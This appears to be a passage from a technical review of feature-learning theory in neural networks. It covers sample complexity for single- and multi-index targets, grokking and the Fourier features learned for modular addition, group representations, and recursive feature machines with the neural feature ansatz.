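Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out the number of examples that a single neuron needs if it sees each example once. There are three cases, and for k of 2 or more the proven upper and lower bounds differ by logarithmic factors:

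| Information exponent | Examples needed | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 100 |
| 2 | d log d | about 460 |
| 3 or more | d^(k−1) | 10,000 for k = 3, 1,000,000 for k = 4 |

Once m is well above zero, the rest of training takes a number of examples proportional to d, whatever the exponent. For k = 4, nearly all of the million examples are therefore used to find the direction. A small change to the target can remove the need for this search. Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer network on 500 inputs, and it got stuck on a plateau when the target was z³ − 3z, but not after they added z to the target.

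When a function depends on several directions, its leap depends on the choice of axes. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ looks like a staircase, but rotating the axes to u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 turns it into √2u₁ + ½u₁² − ½u₂². After the network has learned u₁, the other direction appears only as a square, so the leap is 2. A fully connected network with random starting weights has no preferred axes, so the relevant number is the largest leap over all rotations.

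### One large gradient step

Much of the difference between networks and kernel methods appears after one training step, if the step is large. If the network's output starts near zero, neuron i moves by aᵢ times the average of y · σ′(wᵢ·x) · x. Replacing the slope σ′ with its average over the inputs leaves a multiple of the average of yx. The average of yx is the same for every neuron and points roughly along the linear part of the target.

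Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) proved in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* that this shared vector accounts for nearly all of the first step when the numbers of examples, inputs and neurons are all large and comparable. They then trained the output weights on fresh data. With a learning rate that doesn't grow with the number of neurons N, the step improved on random features, but the network still couldn't beat the best linear predictor. With a learning rate proportional to √N, which corresponds to the μP scaling, the network could outperform a wide range of kernel methods on some single-index targets.

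The large step helps because it makes every neuron respond strongly to the shared direction. The hidden layer then computes many different nonlinear functions of that direction, which the output weights can combine to fit a function of one variable. A kernel method that treats all directions alike has to fit a function of all the variables instead. A cubic polynomial in 100 variables has 171,700 coefficients of degree three, compared with one for a cubic in a single variable.

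A single shared vector can't reveal several directions, so Damian and colleagues subtracted the best linear fit from the labels before the gradient step. The next term in the gradient is then proportional to Hw, where w is a neuron's weight vector and H is the matrix of the target's average second derivatives. For the target x₁x₂, Hw is (w₂, w₁, 0, …, 0). Each neuron moves in its own direction within the plane of the two relevant variables, so together the neurons cover the plane. This signal is about 1/√d, and the noise in an average over n examples is about √(d/n), so the signal exceeds the noise once n is larger than about d².

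For polynomials of degree p in r hidden directions, they proved that about d²r + drᵖ examples are enough. With d = 100, p = 4 and r = 2, this is 21,600 examples, compared with 100 million for a kernel method, again ignoring constants. The result requires H to reveal all r directions. When it doesn't, as with the target z³ − 3z, learning can require many more examples.

The learned directions also transfer. Retraining only the output weights on another polynomial in the same directions takes about rᵖ examples, or 16 in this case, however large d is. Unlike in the kernel limit, the new target doesn't have to resemble the old one.

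In *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2024), Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues proved that with a batch of about d examples, a network can learn only one direction in one gradient step. They compared two targets with Gaussian inputs, x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂x₃. In both cases the network learned x₁. This reduced the error far below that of random features for the first target, because x₁x₂ is linear in x₂ once x₁ is available as a feature. It didn't help with the second target, because x₂x₃ doesn't involve x₁.

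A network can learn a staircase function over several gradient steps if each step uses a fresh batch of about d examples. It can learn a new direction once the target is linear in that direction, given the directions already learned. It cannot learn other directions in any fixed number of such steps, and learning them takes a batch of at least about d² examples.

### Getting more from each label

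The information exponent and the leap measure how hard a target is to learn with one way of training, not how hard it is in general. With squared error and fresh examples, the labels affect the gradient only through averages of y times some function of x, which theorists call correlational queries. Other functions of y can contain much more information about the hidden direction.

Suppose y = z³ − 3z, where z = v·x is the projection of the input x onto the hidden direction v. The labels are uncorrelated with x, so averaging yx doesn't help find v. But y exceeds 2 only if z exceeds 2. Among 2,200 examples with 100 inputs, about 50 have y > 2, and the average of their inputs has a correlation of about 0.86 with v. Replacing y with a variable that is 1 when y > 2 and 0 otherwise lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1.

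*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent k* as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. It is at most 2 for polynomials, however high their information exponent, but it is 4 for z²e^(−z²). The paper proves that statistical-query algorithms with a polynomial number of queries need about d^(k*/2) examples when k* is 2 or more, and it gives an efficient algorithm that needs no more than that. For z²e^(−z²) and d = 100, this is about 10,000 examples, while the number needed for an exhaustive search over directions grows only in proportion to d. The algorithm is a specialised spectral method, so it provides a benchmark for neural networks but does not show that they can match it.

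Ordinary training can transform labels without anyone designing the transformation. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) proves that using the same batch twice is enough to overcome the limits set by the information exponent and the leap for many targets that aren't staircases, although some symmetric targets remain hard. A step on an example moves a neuron's weights by a multiple of yx, so the neuron's weighted sum on that example shifts by a multiple of y. In the second step, the slope σ′ depends on this shifted sum, so the gradient contains nonlinear functions of the label.

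None of this makes parities easy, because their labels take only two values, and any function of a two-valued label is a constant plus a multiple of the label. The plateaus in the previous section therefore come from a harder problem than the plateaus for z³ − 3z, even though the two look the same on a loss curve.

*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that a two-layer network can learn a broad class of multi-index targets with about d examples and d² computation, up to logarithmic factors. The number of training steps for the first layer must grow with d, so analyses of one or a few large steps underestimate what gradient descent can do. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong label noise can make efficient algorithms need many more examples than are needed in principle,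 even for targets that seem easy by the earlier measures. The same obstacle can prevent hidden neurons from learning the features of a multi-index target separately.

### Many jumps in one smooth curve

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, analysed a case in which a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small drops, as Kunin and colleagues suggested. Their target is a sum of many neurons with perpendicular directions, unequal output weights and an information exponent above 2. The network learns each direction abruptly, but at a different time. When the output weights follow a power law, the total loss does too.

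As a simplified example, suppose the p-th neuron of the target has an output weight proportional to 1/p and takes time proportional to p to learn. After the network has learned the first p neurons, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/(p+1)² + 1/(p+2)² + …, which is about 1/p. Ten times as much training therefore reduces the loss by a factor of ten. The loss curve looks smooth because each jump removes only a small part of the loss.

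This doesn't show that the loss curves of large language models arise the same way. Other mechanisms can also produce power laws, and here the loss follows a power law because the researchers built one into the target.

### How far the assumptions reach

Simon and colleagues compare multi-index models to the hydrogen atom and other solvable systems in physics. The comparison is fair for the mechanism, since experiments with deeper networks and ordinary training show the same order of learning, but it is less certain for the exponents.

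Independent Gaussian inputs have the same distribution in every direction, so only the labels can reveal which directions matter. Real inputs have structure. Damian and colleagues note that an earlier proof that networks can learn parities relied on an unbalanced input distribution, which pushed the gradient toward the relevant bits. Input structure could also make the relevant directions harder to find if irrelevant ones are stronger, so the Gaussian results are neither a best nor a worst case.

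Training the layers separately changes how the network learns. While the output weights stay fixed and tiny, the residual hardly changes, and the neurons don't influence one another. In ordinary training, fitting x₁ removes it from the residual, which slows the growth of the weights on x₁. In their 2023 proof, Abbe and colleagues had to cap the weights because nothing else stopped them from growing. The one-step analyses often also use separate data for each layer, which rules out any benefit from reusing examples.

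The step sizes in the proofs depend on the leap, which a practitioner wouldn't know. With a fixed step size small enough for the largest leap, Abbe and colleagues could only prove longer times for the smaller leaps than the conjecture gives, so they had to vary the step size to recover the conjectured times. In their experiments, networks seemed to reach those times with a constant step size. They suspect that training both layers together somehow controls the noise, but they can't yet analyse that case with their methods.

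## Modular addition: features that can be read off completely

In the parity and staircase tasks, each useful feature is an input variable or a direction in the input space. In modular addition, the useful features are numerical properties that the inputs don't encode.

Adding two whole numbers modulo p means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by p, as on a clock face with p hours. With p = 7, 3 + 6 gives 2. In the usual version of the task, each number from 0 to p − 1 has its own input neuron (one-hot coding), so the inputs don't show that 4 comes after 3. Researchers have worked out almost everything that some trained networks compute on this task, so they can test theories of feature learning against known features.

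### Generalising long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as addition or multiplication, then tested them on the remaining entries. In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97 and the model trained on half of the table. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

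The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. For the task of composing permutations of five objects, with about 25–30% of the table as training data, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes generalisation take five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rise together, so there is no grokking. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

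Plots of the output weights gave a hint of what the networks had learned. For modular addition, the numbers lay in a circle.

### Addition as rotation

Place each number a on a circle at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the remainder takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the same point. The features are cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), which are called Fourier features. Two school identities combine them:

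cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

For p = 7 and k = 1, the number 3 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43, and 6 has a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of −0.78. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which are the values for 2.

The network must then give each possible answer c a score. A third identity gives a score that is highest for the right answer:

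cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc)

For each c, cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) are constants, so output weights can compute this. Here are the scores for 3 + 6 modulo 7:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
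| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough in principle to identify the right answer, but only by a small margin. At k = 1 the right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours, and for p = 113 the margin would be only 0.0015. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores across frequencies widens the right answer's margin.

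### Evidence from a trained transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden ReLU neurons that learned addition modulo p = 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data.

The network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five, described the weights from the hidden neurons to the outputs with an error under 0.55% of the weights' overall size. Along each direction, cos(ω(a + b)) or sin(ω(a + b)) explained 93–98% of the variance in the hidden activity. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

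Good fits like these could still miss what determines the network's answers, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly left over from memorisation. Deleting the ten directions from the hidden activity raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Few explanations of trained networks have passed such strict tests, though this one isn't quite complete, since 79 neurons didn't fit the quadratic description well.

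Once the researchers knew the final frequencies, they could track them through training. They measured the test loss using only the five frequencies, and the training loss using everything except them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses were flat, but the network relied increasingly on the five frequencies. The test loss dropped suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

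The useful features therefore grew steadily while the loss curve was flat, much as Barak and colleagues found for sparse parity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers usually find such measures by analysing the finished network and then looking back at earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues accept that theirs can't predict when a network will generalise.

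### What causes the delay

A common explanation is that a network can fit the training data either by memorising or by a general method, and that weight decay gradually favours the general method because it needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues (2023) used this idea to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too little data, and then confirmed the prediction in experiments.

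*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gives a related explanation based on the overall size of the weights. Plotted against weight size, training loss falls and then stays low, in an L shape, while test loss falls and then rises again, in a U shape. A network that starts with large weights can fit the training data at once but generalises only after its weights have shrunk. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Their result fits the earlier finding that large starting weights make training lazy, and several researchers describe grokking as a late change from the lazy to the rich regime.

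It is less clear whether weight decay is necessary. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained did not generalise without weight decay or some other regularisation. But Power and colleagues turned weight decay off for their million-step run on division, and the network still generalised. That run used small random batches of data, whose noise may have had a similar effect to weight decay. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed to generalise compared with most alternatives, so it helps even if it isn't essential. Kernel machines that update their features also grok on modular arithmetic, so the delay is not unique to neural networks.

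### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) distinguishes two addition algorithms that both place numbers on circles, so finding a circle in a network's weights isn't enough to tell which one it uses. The clock, described above, multiplies the sines and cosines of one number by those of the other. The pizza averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at the angle ω(a + b)/2, so its direction determines the sum. Its distance from the centre is |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, so the signal is weak when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle.

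This is also how simpler networks with one hidden layer add. Suppose a neuron has the weight cos(ωa + φ) for the number a and cos(ωb + φ) for b, where the phase φ shifts the wave sideways. It adds the two and squares the result. Let its output weight for the answer c be cos(ωc + 2φ). Multiplying out gives its contribution to the score of c, up to a constant factor:

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) × [ cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ) ]

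Only the first term in the brackets is the right score. The other two depend on the neuron's phase and can outweigh it. For 3 + 6 modulo 7 with k = 1 and φ = 0, the bracketed expression equals −0.35 for the right answer (2) but 1.55 for a wrong answer (0).

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, examined a trained network of this kind with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons. Each neuron had a single frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase, as in the formula. They then replaced the ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed perfect with the absolute value or the square, which give the same output for a sum and its negative, but fell to chance with a cube or no nonlinearity. The network therefore seems to depend on the part of the ReLU that resembles squaring, which produces the products of sines and cosines.

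### Why one neuron isn't enough

The unwanted terms cancel when several neurons share a frequency but have different phases. In the formula above, three neurons with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees are enough. Doubling or quadrupling these phases gives three angles that are again evenly spaced around the circle, so the second and third terms each add up to zero. The first term doesn't depend on the phase, so it remains.

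The common factor cos²(ω(a − b)/2) is the same for every neuron in such a group, so it doesn't cancel. For 3 and 6 modulo 7, it is 0.05 at frequency 1, 0.81 at frequency 2 and 0.39 at frequency 3. The first group therefore contributes almost nothing for this pair, and the other two supply nearly all of the right answer's score. Adding all three groups gives the right answer a score of 1.25, the answers 5 and 6 a score of 0.375, and the rest −0.5. The answers 5 and 6 score second highest because they are twice the inputs, 2 × 6 and 2 × 3 modulo 7. He and colleagues proved that a network with balanced phases and all the frequencies always has these false peaks at twice each input, but that they are lower than the true one. Larger output weights can then bring the probability of the right answer arbitrarily close to 1.

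This makes the frequency group the natural unit of description. A single neuron has a clear frequency, unlike a neuron in a deep linear network, but its phase depends largely on its starting weights, and on its own it can favour the wrong answer. Groups from two training runs can have completely different phases and still compute the same function. The output depends on a group's activity along two directions, one for the cosine of the sum and one for its sine. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, for example, 44 neurons shared frequency 14, and their output weights had only those two significant components.

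### The order in which frequencies appear

Kunin and colleagues used modular addition to test whether Alternating Gradient Flows could predict which features appear and when. They took a list of p numbers, the template, and represented each number a by shifting the template a places, which includes one-hot inputs as a special case. The network received the shifted templates for a and b and had to output the one for a + b. A template is a sum of waves, and the strength of a frequency is the size of its wave (its Fourier coefficient).

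A dormant neuron increases its utility by concentrating on a single frequency, and its utility is highest at the strongest frequency the network hasn't yet learned. This maximum is proportional to the cube of the frequency's strength, because the template enters three times, in each of the two inputs and in the target. Halving the strength therefore makes the maximum utility eight times smaller and, for dormant neurons of a given size, the shortest possible time before activation eight times longer.

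Their example has p = 20, 18 hidden neurons and a template with three waves:

| Frequency | Strength | Shortest wait, relative to the first | Drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 64 | 0.31 |

The loss starts at about 6.56 and falls in three steps, and after each step the output looks more like the template. The waits in the table are lower bounds for neurons of equal size, and neurons that grew during earlier plateaus need less time.

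The 18 neurons ended up in groups with different phases, as in the networks with one-hot inputs. Here each neuron has separate weights for the two numbers, and Kunin and colleagues proved that six neurons are enough to learn each frequency's wave perfectly. Their proof assumes that a whole group activates at the same time, although in the general theory neurons activate one at a time.

### When all frequencies are equally strong

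A one-hot template contains a single 1, and every frequency in it has the same strength. The data then give no reason to learn one before another, and the starting weights decide. Small random weights contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues showed that, early in training, the frequencies within a neuron grow without affecting one another. Let α and β be the sizes of a frequency in the neuron's input and output weights, and let D be the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. Then

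dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

A frequency that starts 60 degrees out of phase initially grows at half the rate of one that is perfectly aligned. Training also pulls D toward zero, and does so faster for frequencies that are already large. As in the other networks with κ = 3, growth speeds up with size, so a frequency that starts slightly larger or better aligned soon becomes much larger than the rest. He et al. proved this for frequencies that start at equal size, where the best-aligned one comes to dominate. Because the starting weights are random, each neuron's frequency is in effect chosen at random, and all 11 possible frequencies appeared in their network of 512 neurons.

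The transformer with p = 113 also had one-hot inputs, yet it kept only five of 56 frequencies. The theory for separate neurons doesn't explain this. One plausible reason is that the transformer first converts each number into a list of 128 trainable values, which all its neurons share. If a frequency becomes slightly stronger in those values, it becomes more useful to every neuron, and weight decay can then remove the weaker frequencies. Nobody has derived from the training process why five frequencies remain, or which five.

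### Other derivations of Fourier features

Kunin and colleagues derive Fourier features by following training from small weights, as do He and colleagues. Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, instead ask which network of a given size has the largest margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score. They prove that, for a sufficiently wide network with squared activations, the largest margin requires each neuron to use a single frequency, with matching phases, and the network as a whole to use every frequency. They measure a network's size by summing the cubes of its neurons' lengths. This is a natural choice because a neuron's output also grows with the cube of its length, but ordinary weight decay imposes a different penalty.

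The result describes the best solution, which training may not reach. However, He and colleagues found that when the weights are small, lowering the cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification) is almost the same as raising an average version of the margin. The gradient therefore favours the same kind of neuron from the start of training.

In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) explains why memorisation comes first. In the first of three stages, the hidden neurons' weights barely change, and the output weights fit the training data using random features. If the fit were perfect, the residual (the remaining error) would be zero and the hidden neurons would get no training signal. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit. For a single feature with value 1 and a target of 1, a penalty of η on the output weight leaves a residual of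 η/(1 + η), or about 0.09 when η is 0.1. This residual contains information about the labels and trains the hidden layer.

In the second stage, each neuron independently maximises an energy that measures how strongly its activity is related to the labels. With squared activations and the full table, every local maximum of this energy is a single frequency, and when p is odd, all the maxima are equally high. With too few training pairs, maxima that don't generalise can replace them. In the third stage, the neurons interact through the residual, which pushes them toward features the network is still missing. Tian tested this with p = 71, 2,048 hidden neurons and 40% of the table. The network grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

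In *Grokking as a First-Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2024) use Bayesian learning to calculate how the neurons' weights are distributed at the end of training, without following training step by step. With little data, the network behaves like a kernel method and doesn't generalise. Above a critical fraction of the addition table, a different distribution becomes more probable, in which neurons specialise in Fourier features. The change is abrupt, like water freezing. Just as water can stay liquid for a while below its freezing point, a network may stay in the memorising state after the other state has become more probable, which would explain a delay in generalising. The theory predicts how much data the change needs, but not how long a particular training run takes.

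The five accounts make different assumptions:

| Account | Data | Loss | What limits the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunin and colleagues | All pairs | Squared error | Nearly zero starting weights |
| He and colleagues, main proofs | All pairs | Cross-entropy | Small starting weights |
| Morwani and colleagues | All pairs | Margin | Fixed total of cubed lengths |
| Tian | Some or all pairs | Squared error | Weight decay |
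| Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel | Some pairs | Squared error | Bayesian preference for small weights |

In all of these accounts, neurons specialise in Fourier features. The features persist when the loss or the regularisation changes, which is good evidence that they come mainly from the task and the form of the neurons. The first three accounts can't explain grokking on their own, because their networks train on every pair and so have no unseen pairs to generalise to.

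The accounts of grokking also disagree about what the hidden neurons learn during memorisation. In Tian's account, their features are still random at this first stage. He et al. trained a network on 75% of the table with strong weight decay and found that its hidden neurons had already begun to favour certain frequencies while it was memorising. Weight decay then removed the other frequencies from each neuron, and the test loss fell. The two experiments differ in their loss, starting weights and share of the data, so both descriptions could be right for their own settings. Freezing the hidden layer at the end of memorisation and keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron would test them, because the network should then generalise much better under He et al.'s description than under Tian's.

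### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, where rotating and then reflecting gives a different result from reflecting and then rotating. In such a group, irreducible representations play the role of frequencies. A representation replaces each operation with a matrix, so that combining operations means multiplying matrices, and it is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. For modular addition, the irreducible representations are the rotations by the angles ωa. The triangle's group has two irreducible representations of dimension one and one of dimension two.

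He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the results on Fourier features to all finite groups in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They proved that each neuron in a two-layer network with squared activations almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation. If that representation consists of matrices, the neuron keeps only a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of pattern within it. The proof assumes one-hot inputs, cross-entropy loss and training on the complete table, with the directions of the neurons' weights trained before their sizes. For the unwanted terms to cancel, the neurons must also spread evenly over all the representations, which the researchers proved only for groups in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter.

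In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) applied Alternating Gradient Flows to sequences of k elements. The network again learns one representation at a time, in an order that depends on how strongly the input coding expresses each one. With one-hot inputs, these strengths are equal, but training still favors representations with fewer dimensions. Other things being equal, a one-dimensional representation has 1.4 times the utility of a two-dimensional one when k = 2, and about 23 times when k = 10. This may be why earlier experiments, which combined only two elements, struggled to detect a consistent order.

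Longer sequences also need larger groups of neurons, because more unwanted terms have to cancel. Marchetti and colleagues' formula gives a required width of 60 neurons for adding two numbers modulo 20, and 56,320 for adding ten. A recurrent network, which processes one element at a time, can avoid this growth by combining two elements, then adding the third to the result, and so on. A deeper network can combine neighbouring pairs in parallel and needs only about log₂ k layers for k elements. Marchetti and colleagues constructed these solutions by hand and didn't prove that training finds them. But the recurrent networks they trained learned the representations one at a time, and the recurrent weights came to connect mainly neurons that shared a representation.

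## Learning features without training a neural network

A model can learn features without training hidden neurons. A standard kernel method predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, but a researcher can fit it, use the result to change the measure, and fit it again. If this procedure reproduces a behavior of neural networks, then that behavior doesn't require trained hidden layers.

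### The recursive feature machine

The best-known algorithm of this kind is the recursive feature machine (RFM), which Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. It uses a kernel that depends on the distance between two inputs:

K(x, x′) = exp(−γ · distance), where distance² = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)

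The constant γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. M is a matrix with one row and one column per input variable. It starts as the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, which gives the ordinary distance. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel predictor f to the training data, using the current M.
2. At each training input, compute the gradient ∇f, which lists how fast the prediction changes with each input variable. Form the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ and average it over the training inputs. The result is the average gradient outer product (AGOP).
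3. Replace M with the AGOP, or with a power of it such as its square root.

The algorithm takes these gradients with respect to the inputs, not the weights, and doesn't use them to minimize a loss. It finds each kernel predictor exactly by solving a system of linear equations.

Suppose there are ten independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is x₁x₂. The target's gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0). In the outer product of this gradient with itself, the first two diagonal entries are x₂² and x₁², which both average 1. The two entries that link x₁ and x₂ are both x₁x₂, which averages 0. The ideal AGOP is therefore 1 in the first two diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere.

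Each of the ten variables adds 2 on average to the squared distance between two random inputs, for a total of 20. Only 4 of that comes from the relevant variables, x₁ and x₂. When M is the ideal AGOP, only that 4 remains. Two inputs with the same x₁ and x₂ then have a distance of zero, however much their other variables differ, so the kernel method has to learn a function of two variables instead of ten.

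The first predictor won't have the ideal AGOP. Suppose its AGOP is 0.5 for each relevant variable and 0.1 for each of the other eight. The relevant variables' share of the squared distance still rises from 20% to 56%. Differences in the other variables now count for less, so the next predictor tends to be less sensitive to them, and its AGOP has more of its weight on x₁ and x₂.

Off-diagonal entries matter when the target depends on a combination of variables. For the target (x₁ + x₂)², all four entries for x₁ and x₂ equal 8, so the squared distance becomes 8 times the squared difference in x₁ + x₂, and the RFM has learned the direction x₁ + x₂ rather than the two variables separately.

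On 121 small classification datasets, RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy. The same kind of kernel without reweighting averaged 83.8%, random forests 82.0% and neural networks 79.4%. Most of the lead over neural networks therefore came from the kernel, and feature learning added 1.6 percentage points.

The algorithm is easier to analyse when the predictor is linear. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) showed that the linear version generalises a classical method for finding sparse solutions by alternately solving a least-squares problem and reweighting the variables. The linear version also outperformed deep linear networks at filling in the missing entries of matrices with only a few modes. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) extends the analysis to noisy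 data with several outputs.

### Different features for different inputs

A single matrix M applies the same features to every input. Suppose the target depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. An RFM gives weight to all seven variables for every input.

*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by combining RFMs with a decision tree. The algorithm fits an RFM for one round, finds the direction the predictor is most sensitive to, and splits the data at the median along that direction. It keeps splitting until each part is small enough, typically at most 60,000 examples, and then trains a separate RFM on each part. In the example, it first splits on x₀ and then finds the right three variables on each side.

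xRFM can also ignore the off-diagonal entries of the AGOP, which makes it select individual variables instead of directions. This suits tables of data, where each column usually has its own meaning. On a benchmark of 300 datasets, xRFM beat 31 other methods on the 100 regression tasks and came third on the classification tasks. The competitors included neural networks and boosted decision trees, the usual choice for such data.

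Researchers also apply RFMs to neural networks. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses them to find directions in a model's hidden activity that represent concepts. An RFM has an advantage over a linear probe when a concept depends on several directions or depends nonlinearly on one.

### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan and colleagues based the RFM on a claim about neural networks. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the input weights of the first-layer neurons. WᵀW has one row and one column per input variable. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights on one variable, and each off-diagonal entry is the sum, over neurons, of the product of the weights on two variables. After the first layer's weighted sums, the squared distance between two inputs x and x′ is (x − x′)ᵀWᵀW(x − x′), so WᵀW plays the same role in the network as M does in the RFM.

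The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that, in a trained network, WᵀW is proportional to the network's AGOP or to a power of it. In other words, the first layer gives the most weight to the input directions that most affect the output. The same claim applies to deeper layers, with each layer's input in place of x.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on networks with five hidden layers, trained on the same 121 datasets. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. In four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting smiles or neckties, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97. RFMs learned similar features. On 12 face tasks, their strongest direction correlated above 0.99 with the strongest direction in the network's first layer. To limit the effect of the random starting weights, the researchers started the first layer near zero and subtracted the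 starting weights before computing WᵀW for the 121 datasets, so the results mostly reflect what training adds to the weights.

The AGOP can reveal unwanted features. One network identified lipstick in photographs with 90.8% accuracy, but its AGOP was largest around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2%. This confirms that the network relied on the eyes, but it only weakly supports the ansatz. The AGOP measures the output's sensitivity by definition, and the surprising part of the ansatz is that the weights match this sensitivity.

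### Why weights match sensitivities

The match between WᵀW and the AGOP is exact if there is only one training example x and the first layer's weights start at zero. Each gradient step then adds a multiple of x to every neuron's weights, so WᵀW is a multiple of xxᵀ. The output depends only on the input's component along x, so the AGOP is also a multiple of xxᵀ. With several examples, this argument fails because the neurons can combine them in different proportions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' proofs for that case require strong restrictions, such as a single gradient step, linear neurons, or later layers that stay random.

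Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, gave a partial explanation for ordinary training. By the chain rule,

AGOP = WᵀSW

where S is the average outer product of the output's gradient with respect to the hidden neurons' weighted sums. If the output were equally and independently sensitive to every neuron, S would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the match would be automatic.

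In practice, S is far from the identity. When the researchers trained a network on the target x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁, WᵀW had a correlation of 0.93 with the AGOP. The correlation fell to 0.53 when they replaced S with a random matrix that had the same eigenvalues. The match therefore depends on the first layer's weights being aligned with how the later layers use them.

Gradient descent tends to produce this alignment because each neuron's step is proportional to its effect on the output. Early in training, the weight changes contribute the following amounts to the two matrices, up to a common factor:

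to WᵀW: XᵀRTRX

to the AGOP: XᵀRT²RX

X contains the training inputs, R has the residuals on its diagonal, and T measures, for each pair of examples, how similarly the output depends on the hidden neurons. The expressions differ only by an extra factor of T. Since T and T² have the same eigenvectors, the two expressions are often highly correlated.

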